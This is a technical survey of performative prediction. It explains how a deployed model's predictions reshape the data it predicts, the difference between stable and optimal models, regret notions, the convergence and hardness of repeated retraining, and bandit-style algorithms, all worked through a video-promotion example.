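# Performative prediction and adaptive agents: regret bounds when a deployed model changes the behaviour it predicts

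## What changes when a prediction alters what it predicts?

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies models whose use changes the data they predict. For example, when a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click and watch. The click then enters the training data as evidence that the model was right. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), contrasts this self-fulfilling loop with a self-negating one, in which a traffic service reports that a road is clear and drivers then fill it. Sometimes the aim of a prediction is to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating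 so that they can help those with low scores, and if the help works, the low predictions turn out to be wrong.

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that data comes from a fixed distribution, which the choice of model does not affect. Without that assumption, the model that fits the data best may not be the best one to deploy.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, then at least one forecast must equal the outcome it produces. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved a modern version of this result, showing that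 accurate prediction can always be achieved efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. He also showed that such predictions are often undesirable.

### The basic definitions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem its present form; the colleagues were Mendler-Dünner and Hardt. Their framework describes a model by a vector of parameters θ and measures its error on a data point z by a loss ℓ(z; θ). The new object is the distribution map D(θ), the rule that assigns to each deployed model θ the data distribution it brings about. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that deploying it produces:

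PR(θ) = expected value of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

The model enters this formula twice, through the loss and through the data. The decoupled risk DPR(φ, θ) separates the two effects by measuring the loss of one model, θ, on data produced by another, φ. Performative risk is the special case DPR(θ, θ).

For example, a platform must decide how strongly to promote a type of video. Promotion at level θ costs θ²/2 and earns zθ, where z is a viewer's interest. The loss is cost minus earnings, ℓ(z; θ) = θ²/2 − zθ, so a negative loss is a profit. Promotion also increases viewers' interest, which averages 1 + 0.25θ at level θ.

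Suppose the platform has been promoting at level φ. Its data show average interest 1 + 0.25φ, and on those data a level θ has decoupled risk

DPR(φ, θ) = θ²/2 − (1 + 0.25φ)θ.

An analyst who treats the data as fixed minimises this over θ and obtains θ = 1 + 0.25φ, which means the platform should set promotion equal to the interest it has observed. But the new level changes interest, so the analyst has to fit again next month. Starting from 0, retraining gives levels of 1, 1.25 and 1.3125, and tends to 4/3. At 4/3, average interest is also 4/3, so retraining no longer changes the level.

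Now let the analyst take the effect on viewers into account. That means setting φ equal to θ before minimising:

PR(θ) = θ²/2 − (1 + 0.25θ)θ = 0.25θ² − θ.

The performative risk is lowest at θ = 2, where it is −1. At θ = 4/3 it is −8/9, so the retrained platform earns 1/9 of a unit less profit in every round than it would at θ = 2.

The framework has two solution concepts. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has lower loss on D(θ), the data that deploying θ produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. In the example, the stable level of promotion is 4/3 and the optimal level is 2, so the stable model is not optimal. At level 2 average interest is 1.5, and an analyst who looked only at those data would recommend cutting promotion to 1.5. If the platform followed the advice and kept retraining, promotion would fall next to 1.375 and then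 continue towards 4/3.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, one can check stability by deploying the model, collecting data, and seeing whether any other model fits those data better. Checking optimality requires comparing models that are each judged on the data their own deployment produces, and the data from one deployment do not show what another would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the evidence never contradicts the model, even though a better one may exist.

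Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also split any change in performative risk into learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means moving the data to a distribution on which low loss is easier to achieve. The move from 4/3 to 2 is all steering. On the old data, with average interest 4/3, level 2 has loss −2/3, which is 2/9 worse than staying at 4/3. The rise in interest to 1.5 then improves the loss by 1/3. This leaves a net gain of 1/9, which an analysis of the old data alone would not have found.

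How far the stable and optimal models differ depends partly on how strongly the population reacts. The framework measures this by the sensitivity ε. The distance between the distributions that any two models induce is at most ε times the distance between the models. Distance between distributions here is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, if promotion shifts every viewer's interest by the same amount, ε is 0.25, and each retraining step multiplies the model's distance from 4/3 by 0.25. When ε = 0, the data do not react to the model, and the stable and optimal models coincide. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, suggest treating ε for a traffic app as proportional to the number of users.

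A stable model need not exist. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give an example from the 2020 paper. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1 under squared loss, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher. When the outcome is 1, retraining moves the prediction to 1, which makes the outcome 0. Retraining then moves the prediction to 0, which makes the outcome 1 again. This cycle never ends, even though predicting 1/2 is optimal. Schools create this kind of jump in outcomes when they help only students below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite data from Wisconsin in which the likelihood of graduation changes abruptly at such a cutoff.

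An important simplification in the framework is that the distribution map has no memory. The same model always produces the same data distribution, whatever the platform deployed before.

### Leaders, followers and commitment

Game theory already had names for the two solution concepts. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower responds. The leader anticipates the response and chooses the action that leaves it best off once the follower has responded. That action and the follower's response form a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a simultaneous game, neither player commits first, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other.

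The promotion example becomes a game if we assume that viewers choose their average interest z to maximise the payoff (1 + 0.25θ)z − z²/2. Their best response is z = 1 + 0.25θ, the same average that the distribution map gives. A platform that moves first substitutes this response into its loss before minimising. The resulting loss is PR(θ), so the platform commits to θ = 2. A platform that moves at the same time as the viewers takes z as given and picks θ = z. The viewers still pick z = 1 + 0.25θ, and both conditions hold only at θ = z = 4/3.

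The same reasoning applies with other numbers. Whenever D(θ) is the followers' best response to θ, the leader's problem is to minimise performative risk, and mutual best response (a Nash equilibrium) is the condition that defines a stable model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) draws the first correspondence for strategic classification, the special case in which people alter their features to get a better decision. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) draws both, but describes the concepts as closely related rather than identical. If the loss is not convex, for instance, a Nash equilibrium may guarantee only a local form of stability.

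The game also shows why retraining cannot keep the platform at the optimum. Level 2 benefits the platform only if it commits to that level, even though 1.5 is the best response to the data. A platform that always responds to the latest data cannot make that commitment.

The game adds a payoff for the follower, but the distribution map doesn't determine that payoff. The map can describe people who act from habit or by mistake, in which case the payoff is fictional. Even when people do optimise, many payoffs fit the same behaviour. With the payoff above, viewers do better at level 2 than at 4/3. Subtracting θ from this payoff, as a penalty for the nuisance of heavy promotion, leaves their choice of z unchanged but makes them worse off at 2 than at 4/3. The platform's optimum is therefore not evidence that viewers gain.

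### Learning one round at a time

The platform in the example could calculate its optimum because it knew how interest responds. A real platform has to choose a level, observe the result and choose again. Online convex optimization (OCO) is the standard theory of such repeated choices, and most regret bounds for performative systems build on it.

Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, sets out the protocol. In each round t, a player picks a point xₜ from a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). The player learns that round's loss function fₜ only after choosing, and incurs a loss of fₜ(xₜ). Each loss function is convex (bowl-shaped or flat, with no separate valleys). The losses don't have to follow any statistical pattern, and an adversary may choose them in response to the player's actions. No player can guarantee a small loss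 against an adversary, so the theory measures regret, which is the player's total loss minus that of the best fixed point in hindsight.

Follow-the-leader, which picks the point that would have had the lowest total loss so far, can fail badly. For example, the player might choose points from −1 to 1 and face losses that are straight lines through zero, with slopes 1/2, −1, 1, −1 and so on. After each round the slopes sum to 1/2 or −1/2, so the method always picks an endpoint next, and the next loss at that endpoint is 1. The player therefore loses 1 in every round from the second onwards, whereas staying at 0 would have given a total loss of zero.

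Follow-the-regularized-leader repairs this by adding a penalty R(x), the regularizer, that discourages abrupt moves. After round t it picks the point x that minimises

η · (sum of past gradients) · x + R(x),

where a gradient is the slope of a round's loss at the point played, and the step size η sets how strongly the method reacts to past losses. With R(x) = x²/2 and the alternating slopes above, the player moves only between −η/2 and η/2 and pays η/2 per round. Over T rounds with η = 1/√T, that comes to about √T/2 instead of about T.

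The general proof has two steps. Hazan first compares the player with an imaginary one who is a round ahead and plays xₜ₊₁ in round t. The imaginary player does at least as well as any fixed point, apart from a one-off cost of at most B²/η, where B² is the range of R over the set. What remains is the price of being a round late. The second step uses the regularizer to show that consecutive choices lie close together, so that lateness costs at most 2ηG² per round, where G bounds the size of the gradients. Altogether

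regret ≤ 2ηG²T + B²/η.

The first term increases with η and the second decreases. Setting η = B/(G√(2T)) makes them equal and gives a bound of 2BG√(2T).

A bound of c√T on total regret grows without limit as the number of rounds T increases, but the corresponding bound on regret per round, c/√T, shrinks towards zero. A hundred times as many rounds cut the per-round bound to a tenth. In the long run, the player's average loss is therefore no worse than that of the best fixed point. Hazan also proves that no algorithm can improve on the √T rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

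The guarantee covers only the run as a whole. *An Efficient Interior-Point Method for Online Convex Optimization* (2023) notes that over a shorter stretch within the run, the regret of follow-the-regularized-leader may grow in proportion to the length of the stretch. The regularizer is unnecessary when the losses have enough curvature, as the promotion loss does, because its θ²/2 term already penalises large moves. Retraining on all past data is the same as follow-the-leader, as Farina and Perdomo point out, and its regret grows only like log T for strongly convex losses.

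### Three kinds of regret

OCO bounds hold even when the losses depend on the player's actions, so they apply to the promotion platform without change. But they don't compare the platform with the alternative it would care about. The literature uses three comparisons.

External regret is the OCO notion. It is total loss minus that of the best fixed model judged on the data that actually occurred:

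Σₜ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σₜ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

Performative regret is the total performative risk of the deployed models minus that of always deploying an optimal one:

Σₜ PR(θₜ) − T · min over θ of PR(θ).

Policy regret is total loss minus what the best fixed choice would have incurred had the population reacted to that choice throughout. Its definition lets the loss in round t depend on everything deployed so far:

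Σₜ fₜ(θ₁, …, θₜ) − min over θ of Σₜ fₜ(θ, …, θ).

For a platform that rests at one promotion level, with interest at its average, the regrets per round are these:

| Regret | What the alternative faces | Resting at 4/3 | Resting at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | The data that occurred | 0 | 1/8 |
| Performative | The data the alternative itself induces | 1/9 | 0 |
| Policy | The reaction to the alternative from the first round on | 1/9 | 0 |

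At level 4/3, external regret is zero because no other level would have done better on the observed data, but the platform's loss is 1/9 per round higher than at the optimum. Level 2 is the optimum, yet its external regret is 1/8 per round, because level 1.5 would have had a loss of −9/8 instead of −1 on the data observed there. A platform that chose its level by external regret would therefore abandon the optimal one.

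The gap also appears in total regret as the platform retrains. If the platform starts at 0 and retrains each round, its total external regret never exceeds 8/15, but its performative regret passes 100 within 900 rounds. Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) point out that stable points do not in general minimise performative risk, so the performative regret of a procedure that converges to them does not grow more slowly than T.

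Whether external regret is meaningful in this setting is disputed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that it loses much of its meaning once the environment reacts. It compares the algorithm with a player who takes a different action while the environment keeps responding to the original one, and no such player could exist. An algorithm can also have low external regret while performing badly. If it repeats an action that provokes the environment into making every option equally bad, its external regret stops growing while its losses accumulate. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) goes further and argues that external regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

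Farina and Perdomo proved that any deterministic algorithm with low external regret can produce a nearly stable system. The algorithm runs for T rounds on bounded losses, and one of its T models is then deployed at random. In expectation over the data, this mixture is stable up to an error of regret divided by T, meaning that no single model would have done better by more than that amount on the data the mixture produces. The proof assumes nothing about the distribution map. In a performative setting, external regret therefore measures how close a system is to stability, which is useful if the aim is to stop endless retraining. The theorem does not contradict Arora and colleagues, since a stable mixture can still be far from optimal.

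The other two notions agree in the table because viewers in the example react immediately and don't remember earlier levels. The loss in a round then depends only on the current level, so evaluating a choice as if the population had reacted to it throughout gives the same result as performative risk. The two notions differ when populations remember earlier models. If a platform drove viewers away last year, interest may be low today whatever the platform does now, and only policy regret counts the resulting loss against it.

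Policy regret is harder to control than external regret. Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Their adversary picks an action that the player has some probability p of choosing first. If the player chooses it, every later loss is 1; otherwise, every later loss is 0. Over T rounds, expected policy regret grows like pT, but external regret is zero because all actions have the same loss after the first round. The player cannot undo the first choice, so any useful bound on policy regret has to assume that the population's memory of past choices is limited or fades.

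## Where does repeated retraining lead?

In the promotion example, each round of retraining brought the platform four times closer to the stable level of 4/3. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this whenever the population's reaction is weak compared with the curvature of the loss. The smoothness β is the most the gradient of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, and the strong convexity μ is the least curvature the loss has in any direction. Together with the sensitivity ε, they give the contraction ratio κ = εβ/μ, and retraining converges to a unique stable model when κ is below 1. In the promotion example, β and μ are both 1, so κ is 0.25.

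### Why weak reactions make retraining converge

The proof compares retraining from two different models, θ and θ′. Retraining from θ produces G(θ), the model that fits D(θ) best. The proof then uses the gradient of the average loss on D(θ), evaluated at G(θ′).

This average loss has its minimum at G(θ) and curves upwards at a rate of at least μ. Its gradient at G(θ′) is therefore at least μ times the distance between G(θ) and G(θ′). On the other hand, G(θ′) is the best fit to D(θ′), so the gradient there would be zero if the data came from D(θ′). Switching the data from D(θ′) to D(θ) moves them by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and each unit of movement changes the gradient by at most β. Putting the two bounds together,

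μ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖, so ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ κ‖θ − θ′‖.

If the best fit lies on the edge of the set of allowed models, the gradient of the loss there need not be zero, but the same argument works with inequalities.

Each round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most κ. If κ is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that there is exactly one stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, and that repeated retraining converges to it. Convergence can be much slower when κ is close to 1. Reducing the distance to the stable model to a thousandth of its initial value takes at most 5 rounds when κ is 0.25, 66 when it is 0.9, and 688 when it is 0.99.

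Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. Suppose the loss is yθ, the model θ lies between −1 and 1, and the population responds with y = εθ. For any fixed y, this loss has no curvature in θ. Retraining jumps from any positive model to −1 and from any negative model to 1, so it never settles at the stable model 0, however small ε is.

Curvature alone does not guarantee that retraining converges either. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with κ exactly 1. The loss is (θ − z)²/2 and the population always responds with z = −θ, so retraining flips the sign of θ every round. In the threshold example from the first section, the outcome jumps at 1/2, so there is no finite ε and no stable model.

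Stable models exist in many cases where retraining fails. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one exists for any finite ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the set of models is closed and bounded. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that fitting each new model to data from several earlier deployments converges to a stable model on a broader class of problems than standard retraining does.

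### Deploying after every data point, or after many

The theorem assumes that the platform sees the whole distribution D(θ) before it retrains. In practice, data arrive one point at a time, and the platform must decide how often to deploy. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) analyses two deployment schedules for stochastic gradient descent, which moves the model a small step against the gradient at each data point. Greedy deployment releases the new model after every step, while lazy deployment takes many steps on data from the deployed model before releasing the next one.

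Both converge to the stable model when κ is below 1. For greedy deployment, the expected squared distance from the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments, as it does for ordinary gradient descent on fixed data. But the curvature μ shrinks to μ − εβ, or μ(1 − κ), because the data's movement undoes part of each step's progress. The long-run bound is inversely proportional to the square of this reduced curvature, so at κ = 0.9 it is 100 times larger than with data that do not react.

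Lazy deployment approximates full retraining. If the number of steps between releases grows like k^α, where k is the number of releases so far, reaching a squared distance δ takes about 1/δ^(1/α) deployments and slightly more than 1/δ^(1+1/α) data points. Greedy deployment needs about 1/δ of each. Leaving out constants, for δ = 0.0001 greedy deployment uses 10,000 data points and 10,000 releases, while lazy deployment with α = 2 uses about a million data points but only 100 releases. The lazy schedule would suit a platform with plenty of data and a slow release process.

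Whether greedy or lazy deployment does better also depends on the strength of the reaction, ε. When Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated the estimation of a mean that shifts with the estimate, greedy deployment did better when ε was small, and lazy deployment did better when it was close to the limit. They also simulated credit scoring, in which applicants change their features to look less risky, and tried ε = 100, about 10,000 times the value at which the guarantee stops. Full retraining still converged, and lazy deployment approached the same result much faster than greedy deployment did. Retraining can therefore converge even when κ is above 1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

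### Finding a stable model when reactions are stronger

When retraining fails above κ = 1, other algorithms are unlikely to find the stable model efficiently in general. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete even for κ only slightly above 1.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. In a network of one-way streets where each junction has at most one way in and one way out, a street that starts at one junction must end at another. But the network may have exponentially many junctions, so following the street to its end could take impractically long. A problem belongs to PPAD if it can be translated into a search for such an end, and it is PPAD-complete if every problem in the class can also be translated into it. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Nobody knows a fast algorithm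 for any PPAD-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would solve them all.

The hardness proof starts from variational inequalities. Such a problem specifies a vector F(θ) at every point θ of a convex set, and asks for a point from which no allowed move goes against the vector there. If F were the gradient of a function, this would be a point from which no allowed move goes downhill. Anagnostides and colleagues turn this into a prediction problem with the loss from the promotion example, θ²/2 − zθ, where θ and z are now vectors. They let the population respond with

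z = θ − λF(θ),

where λ is a small positive number. The gradient of the loss at θ, on the data that θ produces, is θ − z = λF(θ). A model is therefore stable exactly when it solves the variational inequality.

The factor λ controls the strength of the reaction. If F changes by at most one unit per unit of θ, then κ is at most 1 + λ, so a small λ brings κ close to 1. But shrinking F also shrinks the errors, so an algorithm has to find the stable model to within λ times the original tolerance. For the hard problems in the proof, F is affine (linear plus a constant) and the original tolerance is about 0.0147. Finding a stable model to within 0.001 is therefore PPAD-hard for κ as low as 1.07.

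Another of their results requires no assumption about PPAD. If an algorithm can learn about the population only by choosing models and observing what model retraining produces from each, the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even for κ slightly above 1.

At κ = 1, plain retraining can cycle, but the problem is still tractable. One remedy is Halpern iteration, which averages each retrained model with the starting model, giving the starting model less weight each round. In the sign-flipping example, starting from 1 with weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it produces the sequence 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5, 0, ..., which converges to the stable model, 0. The number of rounds needed to reach a tolerance τ grows in proportion to 1/τ.

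The ellipsoid method takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of parameters and in log(1/τ). When retraining never increases distances, the step from θ to G(θ) never points away from a stable model, so each trial rules out about half of the remaining region. Anagnostides and colleagues extended the method to κ up to about 1 + τ⁴. They also cite an algorithm by Jelena Diakonikolas that takes time polynomial in 1/τ and works for κ up to about 1 + τ. The hard cases begin when κ exceeds 1 by an amount of the same order, so the gap between feasible and hard cases is narrow.

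### Mixing models instead of choosing one

These hardness results concern a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo avoid them by using the random mixture described in the first section, which draws from the models θ₁ to θ_T produced by an algorithm with low external regret.

To see why the mixture is nearly stable, fix any alternative model θ*. The mixture's disadvantage against θ* is the average over rounds of the expected difference

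ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ*), with z drawn from D(θₜ).

In each round, the algorithm observes the difference in loss on a single data point zₜ, not this expectation. Over the whole run, the observed differences add up to at most the external regret, by definition. Since a deterministic algorithm fixes θₜ before the population produces zₜ, the gap between the expected and observed difference in each round is zero on average, given everything that happened earlier. These gaps therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and their expected sum is zero. The mixture's expected disadvantage is thus at most the regret divided by T.

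The proof uses the distribution map only as the source of zₜ, so the map can be discontinuous or arbitrarily sensitive to the deployed model. The regret bound still holds because online convex optimization (OCO) already allows losses that depend on the model.

Known regret bounds give rates of convergence. Let G bound the gradients and D the diameter of the set of models. For convex losses, online gradient descent yields a mixture of models that is stable to within 1.5GD/√T after T rounds. For μ-strongly convex losses, retraining on all past data gives a stability error of at most G²(1 + log T)/(2μT). With all constants equal to 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes 22,500 rounds in the convex case and about 340 in the strongly convex case. Squared loss in linear regression falls between these cases because one data point does not determine all the parameters, but the online Newton step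 achieves a rate of about d·log T/T with d parameters.

These rates hold on average over possible runs. For the mixture from a single run, Farina and Perdomo's high-probability bound has an extra term of order 1/√T, even when the loss is strongly convex.

The threshold example illustrates the result. Suppose the first model is 1/2 and the analyst retrains on all past data, which for squared loss means predicting the average outcome so far. The models are then 1/2, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. The outcome is 1 whenever the model is 1/2 and 0 whenever it is higher. After an even number of rounds, half the outcomes are 1, so the best fixed model in hindsight is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. The loss of the mixture of the first 100 models is only 0.018 higher, and that of the first 10,000 is only 0.0003 higher.

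An even mixture of 0.49 and 0.51 does about as well, with an error of 0.0101. Moving the two models closer to 1/2 reduces the error further, but no mixture brings it to zero. Since 1/2 is also the performatively optimal model here, these mixtures are nearly optimal as well as nearly stable.

Running an algorithm for thousands of rounds means deploying thousands of models. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced this number to about d·log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the tolerance. Their method deploys a model, estimates the gradient from a batch of data, and uses it to rule out some of the remaining models. When few are left, it computes the weights of the mixture without further deployments. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, 10 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001 require roughly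 70 deployments, compared with about a million for gradient descent on convex losses. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when τ is below 1/d.

The mixtures from this method satisfy a slightly stricter version of stability that replaces each difference in loss with its linear approximation. When κ is at most 1, the average of the models in such a mixture is a stable model, so the platform need not randomise. The loss must still be convex. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex loss for which every mixture is at least 1/4 away from stability.

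### Several learners, and populations that remember

Traffic depends on the routes that all navigation apps recommend, so each app's data depend on its competitors' models as well as its own. Farina and Perdomo extended their proof to this case. If every learner has low external regret, the mixture that draws one round at random from their joint history and uses every learner's model from that round is nearly stable, meaning that no learner could do much better on its own data by switching to a fixed model. The models have to come from the same round because the learners' choices may be correlated.

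Earlier work by Narang and colleagues guaranteed convergence to a single stable set of models only if the squares of the learners' contraction ratios added up to less than 1. The mixture result does not need this condition, which would require each of 100 identical learners to have a ratio below 0.1.

The proof also covers populations with memory, where the data in round t depend on every model deployed so far, but its conclusion is weaker for them. It shows that no fixed model would have had much lower loss on the data the run produced. A mixture of the deployed models might still be unstable if the platform deployed it afterwards, because the population may have changed in the meantime and a different order of deployment could have produced different data.

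### Stability with linear performative regret

Even where retraining converges quickly, the stable model may be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* gives a family of examples in which this happens whenever κ lies between 1/2 and 1. For instance, take the loss θ²/2 − zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the population respond with z = 0.75θ. Each round of retraining multiplies the model by 0.75, so it converges to 0. The performative risk is

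PR(θ) = θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −θ²/4,

which is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1. A platform that starts at the optimal model 1 and retrains will move steadily towards the worst model. Its performative regret after T rounds is about T/4 − 0.57, which grows linearly.

Mixtures do not remove the problem. Always deploying 0 is stable, but so is drawing −1 or 1 with equal probability, which has the lowest possible performative risk. The few-deployments method satisfies a stricter condition than stability, but the only mixture that meets it exactly in this example is always deploying 0, which has higher performative risk.

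## What regret is achievable when people react at once in an unknown way?

To find its optimum at 2, the promotion platform has to try levels other than the stable 4/3, and some of them will cost it money. It does not know the distribution map D(θ) in advance, and how slowly its performative regret can grow depends on what it can assume about that map. In the simplest case, people react fully within each round and earlier models have no effect on their behaviour.

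### Treating each model as an arm of a bandit

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, known as arms, in which the player sees only the payoff of the arm it picks. Performative prediction is a bandit problem if we treat each model as an arm and the average loss on the round's data as a noisy payoff. The platform cannot try all of the infinitely many models, so it needs some assurance that similar models have similar risk.

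Jagadeesan and colleagues derive this guarantee from two constants. L_θ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the model, and L_z is the most it can change per unit of change in a data point. Moving the model by one unit changes the loss directly by at most L_θ. It also moves the data by at most ε, which changes the loss by at most a further L_zε. The performative risk therefore changes by at most L = L_θ + L_zε per unit of change in the model.

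The simplest method places a grid over the models and runs a standard bandit algorithm on the grid points. With d parameters and spacing r, the grid has about 1/r^d points. Regret against the best of K arms is about √(KT), so regret against the best grid point is about √(T/r^d). That point may also be worse than the best model by about r per round (taking L to be 1), which adds rT. The two terms are equal at r = T^(−1/(d+2)), which gives a total regret of about T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

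*Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2013) improves on the grid with the zooming algorithm, which starts with a coarse set of arms and adds new ones only where payoffs have been high. The algorithm's regret has the same form, but d is now the zooming dimension, which measures how many arms are nearly optimal. It is the smallest d such that, for every δ, about 1/δ^d sets of diameter δ/8 can cover the arms whose payoff is between δ and 2δ below the best.

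If the payoff falls linearly from a single peak, these arms lie within about δ of the peak. A fixed number of sets covers them, so the zooming dimension is 0 and regret grows like √T. If the peak is smooth and rounded, the arms lie within about √δ of it. Covering them takes about 1/δ^(d/2) sets, where d is the number of parameters, so the zooming dimension is d/2. The promotion example has one parameter and a rounded optimum, so its zooming dimension is 1/2 and its regret grows like T^0.6. Over a million rounds that is about 4,000, ignoring constants, compared with 10,000 for the grid. When many very different models are nearly optimal, the zooming dimension can be as large as the number of parameters.

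### Using the data from each deployment

A bandit algorithm reduces each round's data to a single number, the average loss of the deployed model. But after deploying φ, the platform has data from D(φ) and knows the loss function, so it can also calculate the decoupled risk DPR(φ, θ), which is the loss any other model θ would have had on those data. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this richer information performative feedback.

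The decoupled risk differs from PR(θ) because deploying θ would have moved the data. But the data would have moved by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, which changes the average loss by at most L_z times that distance. So

DPR(φ, θ) − L_zε‖θ − φ‖ ≤ PR(θ) ≤ DPR(φ, θ) + L_zε‖θ − φ‖.

The bounds do not depend on L_θ, because the platform can calculate exactly how the loss depends on θ. They hold even if the loss jumps as θ changes.

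Suppose promotion can range from 0 to 3 and all viewers have the same interest. Then L_z is 3, L_zε is 0.75 and L_θ is 2. The platform deploys levels 0 and 2 for long enough to measure everything precisely, and finds risks of 0 and −1. It can now rule out any level whose risk must be above −1.

A bandit method can use only the two risks and the constant L = 2.75. These imply that PR(θ) is at least −2.75θ, which rules out levels below 0.36 but none above 2. With performative feedback, the data from level 0 give a lower bound of θ²/2 − 1.75θ, which rules out everything below 0.72. The data from level 2 give a lower bound of θ²/2 − 1.5θ − 0.75(θ − 2), which exceeds −1 for every level above 2.5 and so rules those levels out. The platform can reject all these levels without any viewer experiencing them, which Jagadeesan and colleagues count as an advantage for the people affected as well as for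 the platform.

The weaker the reaction, the more each deployment reveals. If ε is 0, the data from one deployment are enough to evaluate every model.

### Eliminating models in phases

Jagadeesan and colleagues turn these bounds into an algorithm that keeps a set of active models, meaning those that could still be optimal. At first every model is active. Each phase has an error tolerance γ, which starts at 1 and halves from one phase to the next. Within a phase the algorithm does the following:

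1. It chooses a set of candidates such that every active model lies within a distance r = γ/(L_zε) of some candidate.
2. It picks a candidate at random and deploys it for about 1/γ² rounds, which is long enough to estimate its decoupled risk to within γ for all models at once.
3. It updates the lower bound on each active model's risk and the upper bound on the lowest possible risk. It then removes every model whose lower bound exceeds that upper bound by more than 2γ.
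4. It drops any candidate that no longer has an active model within distance r, and returns to step 2 until no candidates are left.

The margin is 2γ because sampling error can raise the optimal model's lower bound by γ and reduce the upper bound by γ. With a smaller margin, the algorithm might remove that model by accident. The algorithm can keep using a candidate after ruling it out as an optimum, because it may still need the candidate's data to judge an active model nearby.

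Any model that survives a phase has a risk within 8γ of the optimum. Sampling error accounts for 4γ of this bound. The distance between a model and the nearest candidate accounts for the other 4γ, because it adds L_zεr = γ each of the four times it enters the bound.

The regret bound follows from adding up the phases. Jagadeesan and colleagues scale the problem so that losses lie between 0 and 1 and no model is further than 1 from the origin. While γ is above L_zε, r is above 1 and a single candidate covers all the models. Deploying it for 1/γ² rounds, at a cost proportional to γ per round, adds about 1/γ to the regret. Later phases need about 1/r^d candidates, so they add about (L_zε)^d/γ^(d+1). These costs grow from phase to phase, so the last one dominates. If the algorithm reaches tolerance γ, the remaining rounds cost about γT. Choosing γ to balance these costs gives, up to constants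 and logarithms,

performative regret ≤ √T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (L_zε)^(d/(d+2)).

The dimension d in this bound is the sequential zooming dimension. It counts only the candidates that earlier deployments in the same phase would not have eliminated, so it is never larger than the ordinary zooming dimension for the same constant.

Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000. The second term depends on both the dimension and the strength of the reaction:

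| Dimension d | Rate in T | L_zε = 1 | L_zε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(3/4) | 31,600 | 3,160 |
| 10 | T^(11/12) | 316,000 | 6,800 |

Since losses lie between 0 and 1, a regret of 316,000 is almost a third of the worst possible. The zooming algorithm's bound has L_θ + L_zε in place of L_zε, so if L_θ is 1, the bound stays close to the larger figures no matter how weakly people react.

The improved bound also grows with the Rademacher complexity of the loss, a measure of how well the models can fit random noise, because the estimates in step 2 must be accurate for all models at once. This complexity is polynomial in the number of parameters for many types of model, but for very flexible ones the zooming algorithm may have the better guarantee. The improved algorithm also requires the value of L_zε, and ε is generally unknown. Step 3 requires a search over all models, which can be computationally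 hard.

### When the response is linear

A platform that knows the form of the response can do much better. In a location family, the data are

z = z₀ + Mθ,

where z₀ comes from a fixed base distribution and M is an unknown matrix. The promotion example has this form, with M = 0.25. So do some models of people who change their features to get a better decision. The platform now has to learn only M, and every deployment provides information about it.

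Jagadeesan and colleagues adapted LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm for payoffs that are linear in the choice. After each round, the adapted algorithm fits M by least squares and keeps a set of matrices that remain plausible. It calculates each model's lowest risk under any of these matrices and deploys the model with the lowest result. That model is close to optimal if its calculated risk is accurate, and if the calculated risk is too low, the new data rule out the matrices that produced it.

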